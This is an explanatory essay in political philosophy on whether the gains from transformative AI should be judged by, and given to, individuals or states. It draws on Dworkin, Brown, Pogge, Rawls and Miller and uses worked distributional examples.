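# Who should receive the gains from transformative AI, individuals or states

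## What the gains are and which questions must be kept apart

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It could make the world as a whole far richer, and philosophers, economists and governments disagree about who should get the gains. Most international plans for sharing them are about countries, such as what poor countries should receive or which funds governments should pay into and draw from. Many philosophers reply that only people can be hungry or ill, so a distribution has to be judged by what it does to each person. Others hold that claims to a share properly belong to states, or to the peoples who live under them.

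The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects on the world, not by how closely it resembles a human mind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines the term and gives three ways AI could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that brings about the transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or an application of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the change. The definition doesn't require the transition to be good for anyone, as the third route shows. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh 2026), by two philosophers at Google DeepMind, therefore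 distinguishes transformational technology from beneficial technology. A technology is transformational if it profoundly affects many aspects of life, and beneficial if it can be expected to create enormous value, which depends on how people distribute and use the technology.

### The forms the gains take

A gain from AI reaches somebody first, and who that is depends on the form it takes.

When AI makes goods and services cheaper, the people who buy them gain. If software can draft a contract or read a scan for a few cents, people who could never afford a lawyer or a radiologist get a new service, and people who could afford one save money. Some of these gains do not appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a volume of conference papers from 2025,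 summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital services and much of the improvement in the quality of personalised ones.

Wages go to workers, and it is uncertain even whether AI will raise or lower them. AI may raise a nurse's pay if it helps her see more patients, or eliminate it if it replaces her. In the same volume, Restrepo models an economy in which machines can do essentially all economically valuable work. Wages in that economy may settle near the cost of the computing power needed to replicate what the worker does, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. A falling share in this long-run model doesn't mean wages must fall, because they can hold steady or even rise while the economy grows much larger.

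Most of the gains that workers do not receive go to owners, as profits and rising share values. Athey and Morton, also in that volume, argue that high fixed costs, network effects and advantages in data tend to concentrate the supply of AI in a few firms. They describe a "double harm" to workers in countries that import AI, in which some lose their jobs and everyone's remaining income buys less because the foreign supplier can charge monopoly prices. In their analysis, AI that raises productivity can still leave an importing country worse off.

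Tax revenue goes to governments, and mostly to those with profits, wages or sales to tax. Agrawal and colleagues say that taxes on labour income could not work in the long run that Restrepo describes. A country with no AI companies and a shrinking wage bill would then have little left to tax.

Access to models and computing power is a gain in kind, and the easiest to overstate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention several routes to it, including the open release of models, services that are free at the point of use, and provision by the state. They count something as a material benefit only if the individual is in a position to experience it, which rules out opportunities that depend on things the person lacks. They cite an International Telecommunication Union figure that some two billion people have no Internet access. A free chatbot doesn't benefit those people directly, though they may still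 gain if their clinic or school uses one.

The gains start out geographically concentrated. The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American companies, and so is Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips. The strongest makers of open models, which anyone may download and run, are in China. Meanwhile, one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote. Saying that the gains go to America is also imprecise, because a pension saver in Toronto may own part of a Californian AI company while the cleaner in its offices owns none.

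### Four questions in one

"Should the gains go to individuals or to states?" sounds like a single question, but it contains four.

1. Whose interests count ultimately, and not merely as a means to something else?
2. What is the unit of assessment? In other words, whose condition does one measure when judging a distribution: a person's, a household's, a country's?
3. Who is the recipient, the party that actually gets the money, shares or access?
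4. Who owes the transfer?

An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Suppose several rich governments tax AI profits and grant $200 million to the health ministry of a poor country. The ministry spends it on vaccines, clinics and a system that helps nurses diagnose pneumonia. The donors judge the grant by how many children die before the age of five. The recipient here is a state, and the parties that owe the transfer are states too. Yet the interests that count are those of the children and their families, and the donors measure what happens to children. If the ministry's budget rises by $200 million and just as many children die, the grant has failed by this test, even though the whole sum arrived in the country. (A national death count can itself hide whose children are dying, so a careful individualist would want it broken down by district and family income.)

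Conversely, a government might send cash to every adult and judge the scheme a success if national income grows. Individuals then receive the gains, but the government assesses the effect on the country as a whole.

Mixing these questions produces bad arguments on both sides. Some readers conclude that because only people matter, the money must go straight into people's bank accounts, but that follows only if direct payments do more for people than a clinic does. Others note that states sign the treaties and pay the bills, and conclude that success should be measured by states' average incomes.

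The fourth question needs the most care because the other three leave it so open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) distinguishes international justice, which concerns what states owe one another, from global justice, which concerns what human beings owe one another. Inquiries into global justice usually still assign duties to states, but they also consider other parties, such as companies and international organisations. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think responsibility for global injustice falls first on wealthy nations, or on those who profit most from global supply chains. They also think the people and firms who build AI may have to act when governments fail to.

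### Ethical individualism, cosmopolitanism and statism

Ethical individualism is the view that only individuals' lives matter ultimately, and that each matters equally. A nation or a culture can still matter enormously because of what it does for its members. The view is distinct from egoism and implies no preference for small government; an ethical individualist may well want high taxes and a large public health service. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the phrase more specifically to mean that all lives are equally important and that each person has a special responsibility for their own.

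Cosmopolitanism, in the moral sense that concerns this debate, is the view that every person is an equal unit of concern for everyone, whatever their country. Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, takes it apart into four commitments:

- *Normative individualism*: persons are the ultimate units of moral concern, and families, nations or states count only through their members.
- *Impartiality*: a given fate weighs the same whoever suffers or enjoys it.
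- *All-inclusiveness*: every human being counts.
- *Generality*: each person's standing binds everyone, compatriot or not.

None of this requires a world government. Pogge treats the choice of political system as a partly empirical matter. The cosmopolitan asks which arrangement best serves human interests, counting everyone's equally, and that might be a system of sovereign states.

Statism is the view that full duties of distributive justice hold only among members of the same state. *A normative foundation for statism* (Smith 2021) defends a version based on the state's power to coerce, on which "egalitarian distributive obligations only exist between co-citizens". Most statists still care about persons rather than states. *Four liberal-egalitarian models of global justice* (Culp 2013) lists normative individualism among the premises that statists share with their opponents. Michael Blake,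 one of the statists Culp discusses, begins from equal respect for all human beings. He concludes that everyone has a claim to the conditions of an autonomous life, and that fellow citizens have a further claim on one another to equal shares.

So cosmopolitans and statists of Blake's kind agree on the first question but disagree on the fourth, which is who owes what to whom. The political philosopher John Rawls departs further from individualism in his work on international affairs. On Pogge's reading, Rawls treats peoples, not persons, as the only units of moral concern in that work.

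### Four principles for dividing a gain

Someone who has settled all four questions still needs a principle for ranking distributions. Four such principles are common in the literature, and a small example shows how their rankings differ. In a world of three people, a farm labourer, a nurse and a shareholder, there are four plans for sharing the gains from AI. The numbers measure how well each person's life goes under each plan.

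| Plan | Labourer | Nurse | Shareholder | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 36 | 53 | 11.0 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 25 | 50 | 12.0 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 10.4 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 11.3 |

*Greatest total*, the utilitarian principle, favours A because A has the higher sum of benefits. On this principle it doesn't matter who receives them, so the labourer's 1 is no objection.

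*Priority to the worse off*, or prioritarianism, gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. It applies a function *f* to each person's level *x* and adds up the results, where *f* always rises but ever more slowly. The last column uses the square root for *f*. Lifting the labourer from 1 to 4 then counts as much as lifting the shareholder from 25 to 36, since each adds one to the sum. B has the higher total on this scale. Prioritarians must also decide how steeply the weight should fall as people become better off. If *f* is nearly a straight line, they would pick A, as utilitarians do.

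Under *Equality*, C is the best plan because it is the only one with no gap between people, even though its total benefit is 17 units lower than A's. Egalitarianism is easy to confuse with prioritarianism because both tend to favour the poor. An egalitarian objects to the gap itself, whereas a prioritarian cares how badly off the labourer is and would care just as much if the shareholder did not exist.

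*A minimum for all*, also called sufficientarianism, requires only that nobody fall below some threshold, such as a poverty line or the level of a minimally decent life. If the threshold is 10, only plans C and D pass. The principle by itself gives no reason to prefer either, but someone who also cared about the total would choose D.

Rawls's rule for a single society, the difference principle, resembles priority but is stricter. It allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst-off position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains. Rawls applied it to goods such as income and opportunity, not to well-being. Applied to these numbers, it would select C, because the lowest person gets 12 under that plan and less under any other.

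The units here are benefits, not dollars. The philosopher Derek Parfit notes of similar examples that benefits may include health, education or length of life as well as happiness, and that an extra sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utilitarian therefore already has a strong reason to send much of the money from AI to the poor. A prioritarian has a second reason, which applies even when the rich and the poor would benefit equally.

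All four principles can take persons as their unit, so ethical individualism does not determine which one is right. But none of them requires that unit, since the arithmetic works just as well with three countries in the columns and average incomes in place of lives.

### Which individuals count

Individualism also leaves open who counts as an individual. Pogge's definition refers to human beings, or persons, as does most of the literature on global justice. But if what ultimately matters is how things go for those who have lives to lead, others may count too. Future people will have lives, and AI profits paid out this year cannot be invested for them. Some philosophers extend equal concern to all creatures that can suffer, in which case cheaper meat might be a loss on balance. AI systems are a harder case. If some of them had interests of their own, they might have a claim to the gains they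 help produce, but a rule that counts each individual equally would be hard to apply to a system that its makers can copy a million times. The literature on who should receive the gains is mainly about living humans, and "person" and "individual" have that meaning here.

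## The case for judging by effects on individuals

Ronald Dworkin gave ethical individualism its most systematic statement, but he applied it within each country separately. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that a legitimate government must treat all its citizens with equal respect and concern. Other philosophers have asked why the principles behind that argument should apply only among fellow citizens.

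### Dworkin's two principles

Dworkin's ethical individualism combines two principles. The *principle of equal importance* holds that it matters objectively and equally for everyone that human lives be "successful rather than wasted", and the *principle of special responsibility* holds that each person has a special responsibility for their own life. According to a review of the book in the New York Review of Books, Dworkin concluded from the first that laws and policies should make people's fates as independent as possible of their economic background, gender, race and natural abilities, and from the second that laws should let people's fates depend on their choices. On this view, a translator whose trade collapses because software does the work for free would have a claim on her fellow citizens, at least if she could not have foreseen it, but a neighbour who turned down the same income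 to work two days a week would not.

Dworkin used an imaginary auction to work out what equal shares would be. Shipwrecked people land on an empty island, each gets the same number of tokens, and they bid for everything on the island. The auctioneer reruns the sale until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle to their own, which Dworkin called the envy test. People then work and trade, and someone who works harder may end up richer without wronging anybody. Dworkin would compensate people for illness, disability and a lack of marketable talent, based on how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risks.

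Dworkin's later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) argues from self-respect that all lives matter equally, and *Dignified Morality* (Clayton and Stemplowska 2014) reconstructs the argument, which doesn't refer to citizenship. A person who respects herself treats living well as objectively important, and not just as something she happens to want. Her reasons for thinking this about her own life are also reasons for thinking it about anyone else's, because she can't find a reason that picks out only herself or only the members of her group.

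### Why Dworkin stopped at the border

Dworkin nevertheless took the two principles to call for equal resources within a nation state, as Reich (2014) notes in *Equality of Resources*. *Sovereign Virtue*, a critical review of Dworkin's book in First Things, points out that he worded equal importance in more than one way. One version concerns each human life, while another requires a government to act with equal concern for the life of each member of its community. These are not obviously the same principle, since a government could satisfy the second while ignoring everyone elsewhere.

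Dworkin had two reasons for the narrower version. The first is that a society's laws and policies largely determine how it distributes wealth, so its government is responsible for the result. The deeper reason is that governing people threatens their dignity. On Dworkin's account, a dignified life is one that a person directs for herself, but a government claims the right to tell her what to do and punishes her if she refuses. Clayton and Stemplowska explain that he thought such power permissible only within a kind of partnership whose collective decisions serve everyone subject to them. Equal concern is therefore something like a condition for ruling people, so a government doesn't owe it to foreigners, whom it doesn't rule.

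Dworkin recognised a duty to aid strangers outside the partnership, which depends on how badly they will suffer, how great a burden helping would be, and how directly the helper is confronted with their need. The duty is real but modest. He did not propose, for example, that people rich in oil must share its value with distant people who have poorer resources.

Clayton and Stemplowska test this limit with a second shipwreck. The passengers belong to two political communities that want to stay separate on the island. The Primi swim better and grab the most valuable land, leaving the Secondi with an adequate but much poorer area. The two groups share no government and nobody is destitute, so Dworkin's duty of aid hardly applies. Clayton and Stemplowska think the Primi still act wrongly, because they had no right to more than an equal share of the value of the island's natural resources.

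The Primi might say that they claim no authority over the Secondi and merely keep them out, but they do so by force. Clayton and Stemplowska argue that if force is what makes equal concern necessary, then rich countries have egalitarian duties to the people their immigration controls exclude. A defender of Dworkin could answer that turning someone away is a much more limited form of control than taxing, schooling and policing her for life, and so needs less justification. That answer somewhat weakens the argument from coercion, but it doesn't address the original land grab, which looks unfair even before anyone is kept out.

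### Extending the principles to everyone

The political theorist Alexander Brown has argued most directly that Dworkin's own principles support egalitarian claims across borders. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, summarises the theory, which he set out at length in a book of 2009. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Equal importance covers every human life, so a foreigner's success matters as much as a compatriot's.
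2. Special responsibility makes people answerable for their choices, but only against a background of equal opportunity. Nobody chooses where the oil is or which country to be born in.
3. Dworkin thought claims to equal shares arise within a true political community, which has a common government, democracy, integrity in its law and a sense of fraternity. Such a community isn't a necessary condition for them.
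4. Other facts can be enough. A coercive legal and political order extends across the world, and international economic practices profoundly affect which resources each person can get.
5. Individuals therefore have egalitarian claims on people beyond their own state, and Dworkin's auction can help to specify them.

The conclusion is a positive right to a share, which goes further than a right that others refrain from harm.

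In Brown's version of the auction, aliens drive humanity off the Earth and a few survivors from each nation crash on a small planet, where they bid for its resources with clamshells. Brown considers giving the clamshells to national representatives but decides to give them to individuals, citing ethical individualism and the envy test. Letting representatives bid could fail the envy test because a representative might spend a nation's whole allotment on vineyards, and a fisherman from that nation would then prefer the bundle of almost any foreigner with a boat.

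Silicon is valuable largely because some people know how to make chips from it, and they may claim the extra value as their own, a complication that bears directly on AI. Brown replies that many other people help raise silicon's price by buying products made with those chips. He adds that being unable to take part in developing or using technology can itself be bad luck. His survivors can therefore insure against lacking "development talent", a risk they all face equally.

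Miller (2005), in *Against global egalitarianism*, objects that a world of many cultures has no neutral way to measure people's opportunities. The philosopher Avery Kolers raises a related problem for auctions. Bedouin herders who don't want to drill for oil would have to outbid oil entrepreneurs to keep grazing their animals on the desert above it. Brown would sell some desert land under rules against gratuitous drilling, so that herders could bid for it without competing against drillers. This works in a thought experiment, but no real institution could rerun a sale until the whole world was content, so a policy would need some rougher measure of equal shares.

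*On the Usefulness of Luck Egalitarian Arguments for Global Justice* (2008) objects that arguments from luck are largely insensitive to the causes of global inequality, and so demanding that they can support only weak moral claims. People may be poor because their soil is bad or because their neighbours plundered them, and a theory based only on bad luck does not easily distinguish these causes.

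The argument depends most on its fourth step, because someone could accept that all lives matter equally and still deny that trade rules and border guards create a duty of equality. In *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, Caney argues that egalitarian principles apply globally, against Blake's statism. Dworkin never settled the matter. In a note to *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he mentioned Brown's global extension and wrote that he had "so far not taken up" the question. But the disagreement is about how far duties of equality reach, and Dworkin and Brown would both judge a distribution by its effects on people.

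### Pogge's three features

Thomas Pogge defined individualism without reference to government from the start. *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (Pogge, 1992) is the classic statement of his view. It presents his four commitments as three features, which Mikalsen (2019) lists as individualism, universality and generality, with universality combining impartiality and all-inclusiveness.

Each feature rules out a different mistake. Someone who celebrates a country's new AI revenue without asking what its people got violates individualism. Someone who asks only what the men got, or only what the largest ethnic group got, violates universality. A person can accept both and still reject generality, by holding that every life matters equally but that only a person's own government is responsible for them. Many people probably believe something like this. Generality is the part of Pogge's view that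 does most to create duties across borders.

Pogge focuses mainly on institutions. He argues that social institutions directly fulfil or violate human rights, and that governments and other actors share responsibility for those institutions. Applied to AI, this means asking how the rules on patents, taxes and chip exports affect people's lives, as well as whether any particular company behaved badly.

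### Lives, losses and borders

The simplest argument for individualism is that only individuals have lives that go well or badly. Ghana has a good year only if its people do, for example because more of them find work, fewer lose a child, or more feel safe. Dworkin's ethics also supports individualism. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he distinguished having a good life from living well, which he saw as a continuing performance and a responsibility of the individual. A state can't live well on a person's behalf. The argument assumes that nothing ultimately matters unless it matters in somebody's life, and people who think groups have value of their own reject that assumption.

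A second argument is that a country's overall gain does not make up for an individual's loss. Suppose that because of AI, a call-centre worker in Manila loses a job worth $5,000 a year to her, while the owner of a software firm in the same city gains an extra $15,000. The Philippines is $10,000 richer, but the worker is $5,000 poorer unless someone compensates her. A person who endures an hour at the dentist gets a healthy tooth in return, whereas the benefit here goes to someone other than the worker. Philosophers call this distinction between people the separateness of persons, and Rawls made it a central objection to utilitarianism.

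Individualists need only claim that the owner's gain does not compensate the worker, which is hard to deny. They don't need the stronger claim that a larger gain to the owner therefore can't justify the worker's loss. Utilitarians are individualists too, and they reject the stronger claim. They count the worker's loss in full and conclude that a big enough gain to others outweighs it.

Even a utilitarian, though, should find it strange to treat a country's average income as the final measure. Utilitarians offset losses against gains across everybody, but a country's average offsets them only among compatriots, so the Filipino owner's profit cancels the worker's loss but a Californian owner's profit would not. The best reason for treating the two owners differently is that the worker and the Filipino owner live under one tax system, so their government can take some of the owner's gain and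 pass it on to the worker. That's a good reason to care about national income, but the average doesn't show whether the government has actually done this, so we still have to look at what happened to the worker.

Redrawing a border can change who qualifies for aid without changing anyone's circumstances. Suppose a country has ten million people on a rich coast, where income averages $18,000 a head, and ten million in a poor interior, where it averages $6,000. An international AI fund pays $100 a person each year to countries whose average income is below $10,000. This country's average is $12,000, so it gets nothing. If it splits peacefully into two countries, coast and interior, everyone keeps the same house, job and illnesses, but the interior now qualifies for $1 billion a year.

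For an individualist, this is absurd. A farmer in the interior needed the money just as much in December, before the split, so if she has a claim in January, she had one then too. Funds that pay every state the same amount have a similar defect. If each state gets $500 million, splitting a country of twenty million people in two doubles what those people receive.

The example is also an argument against statism, though a less conclusive one. On the statist view, people on the coast had full duties of distributive justice to people in the interior until 31 December, and much weaker ones afterwards. The rich could apparently shed their obligations by seceding. *An invitation to take the question of secession seriously* (Blog of the APA, 2025) uses the real case of Catalonia to show how secession can be a question of distributive justice, including whether duties of redistribution apply to individuals,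 to groups within a state or across states.

A statist can reply that a real secession changes much more than the border. The two populations stop making laws for each other and stop paying into the same treasury. If those relationships created the duties, the duties should change when the relationships end, just as an employer stops owing wages when a job ends. This seems right as far as it goes, but couples who divorce still have to divide the house, and the Primi and Secondi show that two groups can live apart and still owe each other a fair division of what they found. The reply also doesn't help the statist with the AI fund, because the farmer's claim on an international fund never depended on her relationship with the coast.

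### Languages, self-government and the value of groups

Some goods, such as a language or a country's self-government, can only be held in common. Suppose a foreign company offered to run a small country's public services with AI, raising every citizen's income by a fifth, on condition that the citizens gave up their parliament. Measured by individual income, everyone would gain, but most people would think this measure left out something important.

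Individualists can agree, and say that each citizen has lost part of her own life, because she no longer has a say in the laws she lives under. Dworkin thought that directing one's own life is part of living with dignity, which would explain why this is a loss to her. The good is collective in the sense that her vote is worth little unless others can vote too, but she is still one of the people who lose it. So the example counts against measuring people's lives by income alone, but we can still judge outcomes by their effects on individuals.

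This reply may sound as if it reduces a language or a democracy to a tool. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, offer an answer in their discussion of friendships and families. People value these relationships for their own sake, but it doesn't follow that the relationships are valuable unconditionally. A friendship can be valuable as part of a good human life rather than as a means to one, just as a melody is part of a song. Its value then depends on the well-being of the people in it, even though neither friend is using the other.

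They distinguish further conditions that may apply to a thing's value. Living with art might be valuable only if the person enjoys or endorses it, and arguably it loses its value if making the art involved harming innocent people. The same analysis fits a language. Icelandic is useful for everyday tasks, but it's also part of how Icelanders joke, mourn and read their sagas. An individualist can spend AI revenue on speech software for its few hundred thousand speakers because of what the language is worth in their lives.

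The harder objection is that groups have value beyond what they contribute to their members. Imagine that the last 400 speakers of a language freely switch to a larger one, partly because AI tutors and doctors are available in it, and that all of them are better off by their own standards. Many people would still feel that the world had lost something. An individualist can point to descendants who might have wanted the old language, or to outsiders who would have enjoyed its poetry. If the sense of loss survives even when no such people exist, a strict ethical individualist has to call it a mistake. A more relaxed one might say that a language, like a rare beetle, can have value without being good for anyone in particular, but that this value gives no group a claim of justice to money that could buy a child medicine. The relaxed view is less tidy but probably easier to believe, and both views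 would lead to much the same decisions about sharing the gains from AI.

Treating a group's good as an end in itself is also a problem because groups sometimes flourish in ways that harm some of their members. Abizadeh and Gilabert give the example of an abusive relationship, which the people in it may value even though it systematically undermines their well-being. They conclude that the relationship isn't valuable and creates no special responsibilities. Someone who thinks a community's survival matters in itself could treat the abuse as one consideration among others. But if the community's good settled the question, a girl whose elders kept her out of school to preserve the community's customs would have no grounds for complaint.

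Loyalty raises a separate problem. Suppose Anna can help either her brother or a needier stranger. Equal concern for everyone seems to favour helping the stranger, while family ties favour helping her brother. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler sees a genuine tension between these two ideals. Abizadeh and Gilabert reply that equal concern for persons already includes concern for the relationships that make their lives good, including the stranger's relationships with their own family. On their view, Anna faces a conflict between particular duties, and she may sometimes favour her brother without thinking that his life matters more. The argument may not extend to fellow citizens, since nationality is a more controversial case than family or friendship.

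### What the view leaves open

The New York Review of Books reports Amartya Sen's observation that almost any serious political philosophy can claim to be consistent with a principle of equal concern. Even someone who thinks the government should only protect people's liberties will say that everyone gets the same rights. But ethical individualism does rule out treating a rise in a country's average income as settling whether a distribution was good or just. The average may still be useful evidence, especially where nobody has collected anything better.

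Individualists have not agreed on a principle of distribution. Brown argues that because people matter equally, they should have equal shares of natural resources across the world. Blake, also an individualist, limits equal shares to fellow citizens. Pogge concedes to Miller that weak forms of cosmopolitanism are hardly distinctive and that strong forms leave implausibly little room for duties to one's associates, and he defends positions in between.

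Judging by effects on individuals does not settle whether individuals or states should receive the money. Brown's survivors each get clamshells to bid with, but the auction is meant to determine what an equal share is worth. In discussing collective ownership, Brown cites Miller's point that some resources are better kept out of private hands because they sustain ecological processes that benefit everyone, such as the water cycle. Some AI systems might also be better held in common, if a public health service could do more with one shared model than each patient could with a small payment.

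The role of states is just as open. Pogge treats the choice of political system as partly an empirical matter and favours spreading authority over several levels of nested territorial units. Dufek, in *Moral Cosmopolitanism*, doubts that multilevel governance can work for cosmopolitans without a world government, unless they first lower their moral aspirations. Ypi (2008) gives states the largest role. She argues that they have moral standing of their own, which a strict individualist would deny, and that distributive equality among persons can't be achieved without them.

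## The case for states and peoples as the parties to justice

Two groups of philosophers deny that everyone in the world has a claim to an equal share of the gains from AI. One group holds that the parties to international justice are peoples or nations, so the question is what one people owes another. The other shares the cosmopolitan concern for persons but holds that duties of equality bind only those who live under the same state. Nearly everyone in both groups thinks rich countries owe something to poor ones. The dispute is about how much they owe and when the duty ends.

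### Rawls's law of peoples

John Rawls gave the most influential account of peoples as parties to justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He defines a people as having a common government, shared sympathies and a moral character. Unlike a traditional sovereign state, a people claims no right to wage war for its own advantage. Rawls derived rules for peoples by extending the thought experiment from his earlier theory of justice for a single society, in which individuals choose principles without knowing their own talents or class. In the international version, representatives of peoples choose without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is.

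The representatives agree on eight principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These include keeping treaties, staying out of one another's affairs, honouring human rights and helping peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. The representatives don't adopt the difference principle, which Rawls applies within a single society. They know that their people, whichever it is, has enough to run decent institutions, and Rawls thinks a people needs no more.

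Under what Rawls calls the duty of assistance, other peoples must help a "burdened" society become well-ordered. A burdened society is peaceful but lacks the political traditions, skills or resources to be well-ordered. A well-ordered society is liberal or at least "decent", meaning that it respects human rights and consults its members. The duty ends once the society is well-ordered, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls compares this to saving for future generations, which he thinks is a duty only until just institutions are secure.

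Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and observed that Japan had prospered with few natural resources while Argentina had struggled with many. He also drew on Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which food production had not fallen far enough to cause mass starvation under a decent government. In his view, money is often essential but can't repair bad institutions by itself.

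In his lecture notes *Global Justice and Domestic Institutions* (2003), the political philosopher Joshua Cohen reconstructs Rawls's reasons for ending assistance to a people once it has decent institutions, even if its members are still poor. A people has a claim to govern its own collective life, including how much it saves and how fast its economy grows, and decent institutions enable it to do so. Many people also identify with their country and feel slighted when outsiders treat it as inferior, so respect among peoples supports the self-respect of persons. Rawls also assumes that a people unhappy with its standard of living can save more, borrow, slow its population growth or improve its technology. Cohen mentions the fivefold gap in income per person between the United States and Costa Rica. If Rawls's assumption is right, this gap is no insult to Costa Ricans, because they could narrow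 it if they cared to.

John Tasioulas accepts that assistance should have an end point but thinks Rawls sets it too low. In *Global justice without end?* (2005), he argues that assistance should continue until a society respects the right to an adequate standard of living, not merely a right to subsistence.

### Two pairs of countries

Rawls defends the end point with two examples. In one, two countries start with the same wealth and population. The first industrialises and saves more, while the second prefers "a more pastoral and leisurely society" (quoted in the Mises Review). Some decades later, the first country is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first country for the benefit of the second, because both peoples were free to decide and each got what it chose. Under a principle of global equality with no end point, the transfers would continue for as long as any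 gap remained.

In the other example, both populations are growing fast. Both countries treat women justly, but the first emphasises this more. Its women flourish in politics and business, and its population gradually stops growing. In the second country, women freely hold religious and social values that favour large families. The first again ends up twice as rich, and Rawls again thinks it owes the second nothing.

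These examples are persuasive partly because Rawls stipulates that the countries start out equal, both have decent governments, nobody interferes from outside, and everyone could foresee roughly what saving more would do. E-International Relations' *The Difference Principle* objects that Rawls's theory for a single society was largely an attempt to cancel the effects of luck at birth, and that he never justifies a different approach between societies. The reviewer in the Mises Review, published by a libertarian institute, by contrast thinks Rawls's arguments here are excellent and undermine his theory for a single society. If a country may keep what it gained by saving, it is hard to see why a person should not be allowed to do the same.

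Rawls can answer both critics only by pointing to something that fellow citizens share and foreigners don't. On his view, a society's laws and major institutions largely determine what each member gets, and no comparable institutions connect people across the world. This is a substantive claim that the example of the pastoral country doesn't support.

Individuals can also become poor through policies they had no say in, since Rawls's decent peoples need not be democratic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argues that Rawls was wrong to move from tolerating illiberal beliefs within a liberal society to respecting illiberal political cultures. Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, doubts that "a people" is a clear or significant enough notion for the role Rawls gives it. Nigeria, for example, has more than 200 million inhabitants who speak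 hundreds of languages. If its government neglects the electricity grid, it's far from obvious that the neglect reflects the choice of a single people.

### Miller on national responsibility

In *Justice for Earthlings* (2013), David Miller argues that principles of justice depend on the relationships between the people involved. Friends, relatives and business partners owe each other different things, and he sees no reason why we should owe strangers the same as we owe compatriots. He allows that some principles, such as respect for human rights, apply everywhere.

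In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller separates responsibility for an outcome from responsibility for remedying it. Someone who passes a drowning child has a duty to save the child even if they didn't cause the accident. Similarly, rich nations may have to relieve desperate poverty that they didn't cause. But when a nation causes its own moderate shortfall, Miller thinks its members should normally bear the consequences.

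That includes members who opposed the policy. Miller imagines an employee-run factory that pollutes a river. A minority votes for a cleaner process and loses. He thinks the minority must still help pay for the clean-up, because they share the benefits of the enterprise and had a fair chance to persuade their colleagues. Democratic nations are somewhat like this factory, but dictatorships are much less like it, and Miller accepts that their subjects bear less responsibility.

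His best argument concerns self-determination. Suppose an international body took away every country's surplus and made up every shortfall. A nation could vote to retire at 50 or to double its spending on science, and its citizens would end up about as well off either way, so little would depend on its elections. A cosmopolitan who values democracy should worry about this. But the argument applies only to complete equalisation. A tax that took a third of the surplus would still leave each nation with plenty of reason to decide carefully.

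### A child in the country that did not invest

Suppose two democracies each have an average income of $20,000. For fifteen years, one spends 3 per cent of its income, about $600 a person each year, on power stations, engineering schools and data centres. The other spends the same amount on earlier retirement. When AI then transforms the economy, average income rises to $60,000 in the first country and $30,000 in the second.

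The adults in the second country have a fairly weak complaint. They had a vote, and many of them enjoyed the extra years of retirement. They might rightly say that nobody could have known how well AI would pay, which makes the case less clear than Rawls's. But the first country made a risky investment, and if it had failed, its neighbours would presumably not have covered the loss.

A girl born in the second country in the sixteenth year is in a different position. Her grandparents got the early retirement, and Miller's factory example doesn't cover her, because she took no part in the decision and had no chance to persuade anyone. A defender of national responsibility could reply that nobody is blaming her, and that she inherits her country's situation just as children in the first country inherit theirs without having earned it. On this view, any complaint she has is against her own government,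 which can still give her a decent school on $30,000 a head.

This reply is reasonable when the poorer country is comfortable, but much less so at $3,000 a head, when her government may not be able to give her a decent school. It also doesn't match how liberal states treat children at home. They don't let a girl's schooling depend entirely on whether her parents saved, and Rawls thought children of similar ability and motivation should have similar prospects whatever their parents' class. It would be odd to let the choices of several million strangers settle her prospects when her parents' choices shouldn't. So the girl can't be held to a choice merely because her government made it. Other countries could reasonably refuse to rescue the pension fund and still help pay for her education.

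Most governments never had the choice in this example. In his notes, Cohen cites a comparison of 1962 with 1984, in which 76 per cent of the countries that started with less than a quarter of the world's average income were still below that line in 1984. One possible mechanism he describes is that training as an engineer pays when there are other engineers to work with, so people in a country with few skilled workers have little reason to train, and the country stays unskilled. Cohen takes this as support for Rawls's emphasis on domestic institutions, since a capable and accountable government can help a country escape. But this also makes it hard to treat a country's lack of AI investment as a preference.

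Cohen raises a further problem that applies directly to AI. If access to technology, finance and markets depends on global arrangements, a people can have excellent institutions and still be unable to determine its own future. Rawls's duty of assistance would then fall short of its purpose. Cohen concludes that the duty is inadequate as it stands, though he doesn't think this makes cosmopolitanism correct.

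### Population growth and equal shares per person

Rawls's example about family size suggests an objection to any scheme that pays everyone in the world the same amount. Suppose a global AI fund divides $20 billion a year between two countries of ten million people, so that each person gets $1,000. Over the next few decades, one population stays level and the other doubles. If the fund hasn't grown, thirty million people get $667 each. The stable country's total falls from $10 billion to $6.7 billion, and its citizens may say they are paying for other people's decisions to have large families.

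Paying each country a fixed $10 billion would meet that complaint, but people in the growing country would get $500 each while people in the other got $1,000. A child in the growing country would receive half as much because her neighbours had many children, which she could not control. Basing each country's share on its population in some past year, so that no country gains by growing, would have the same effect.

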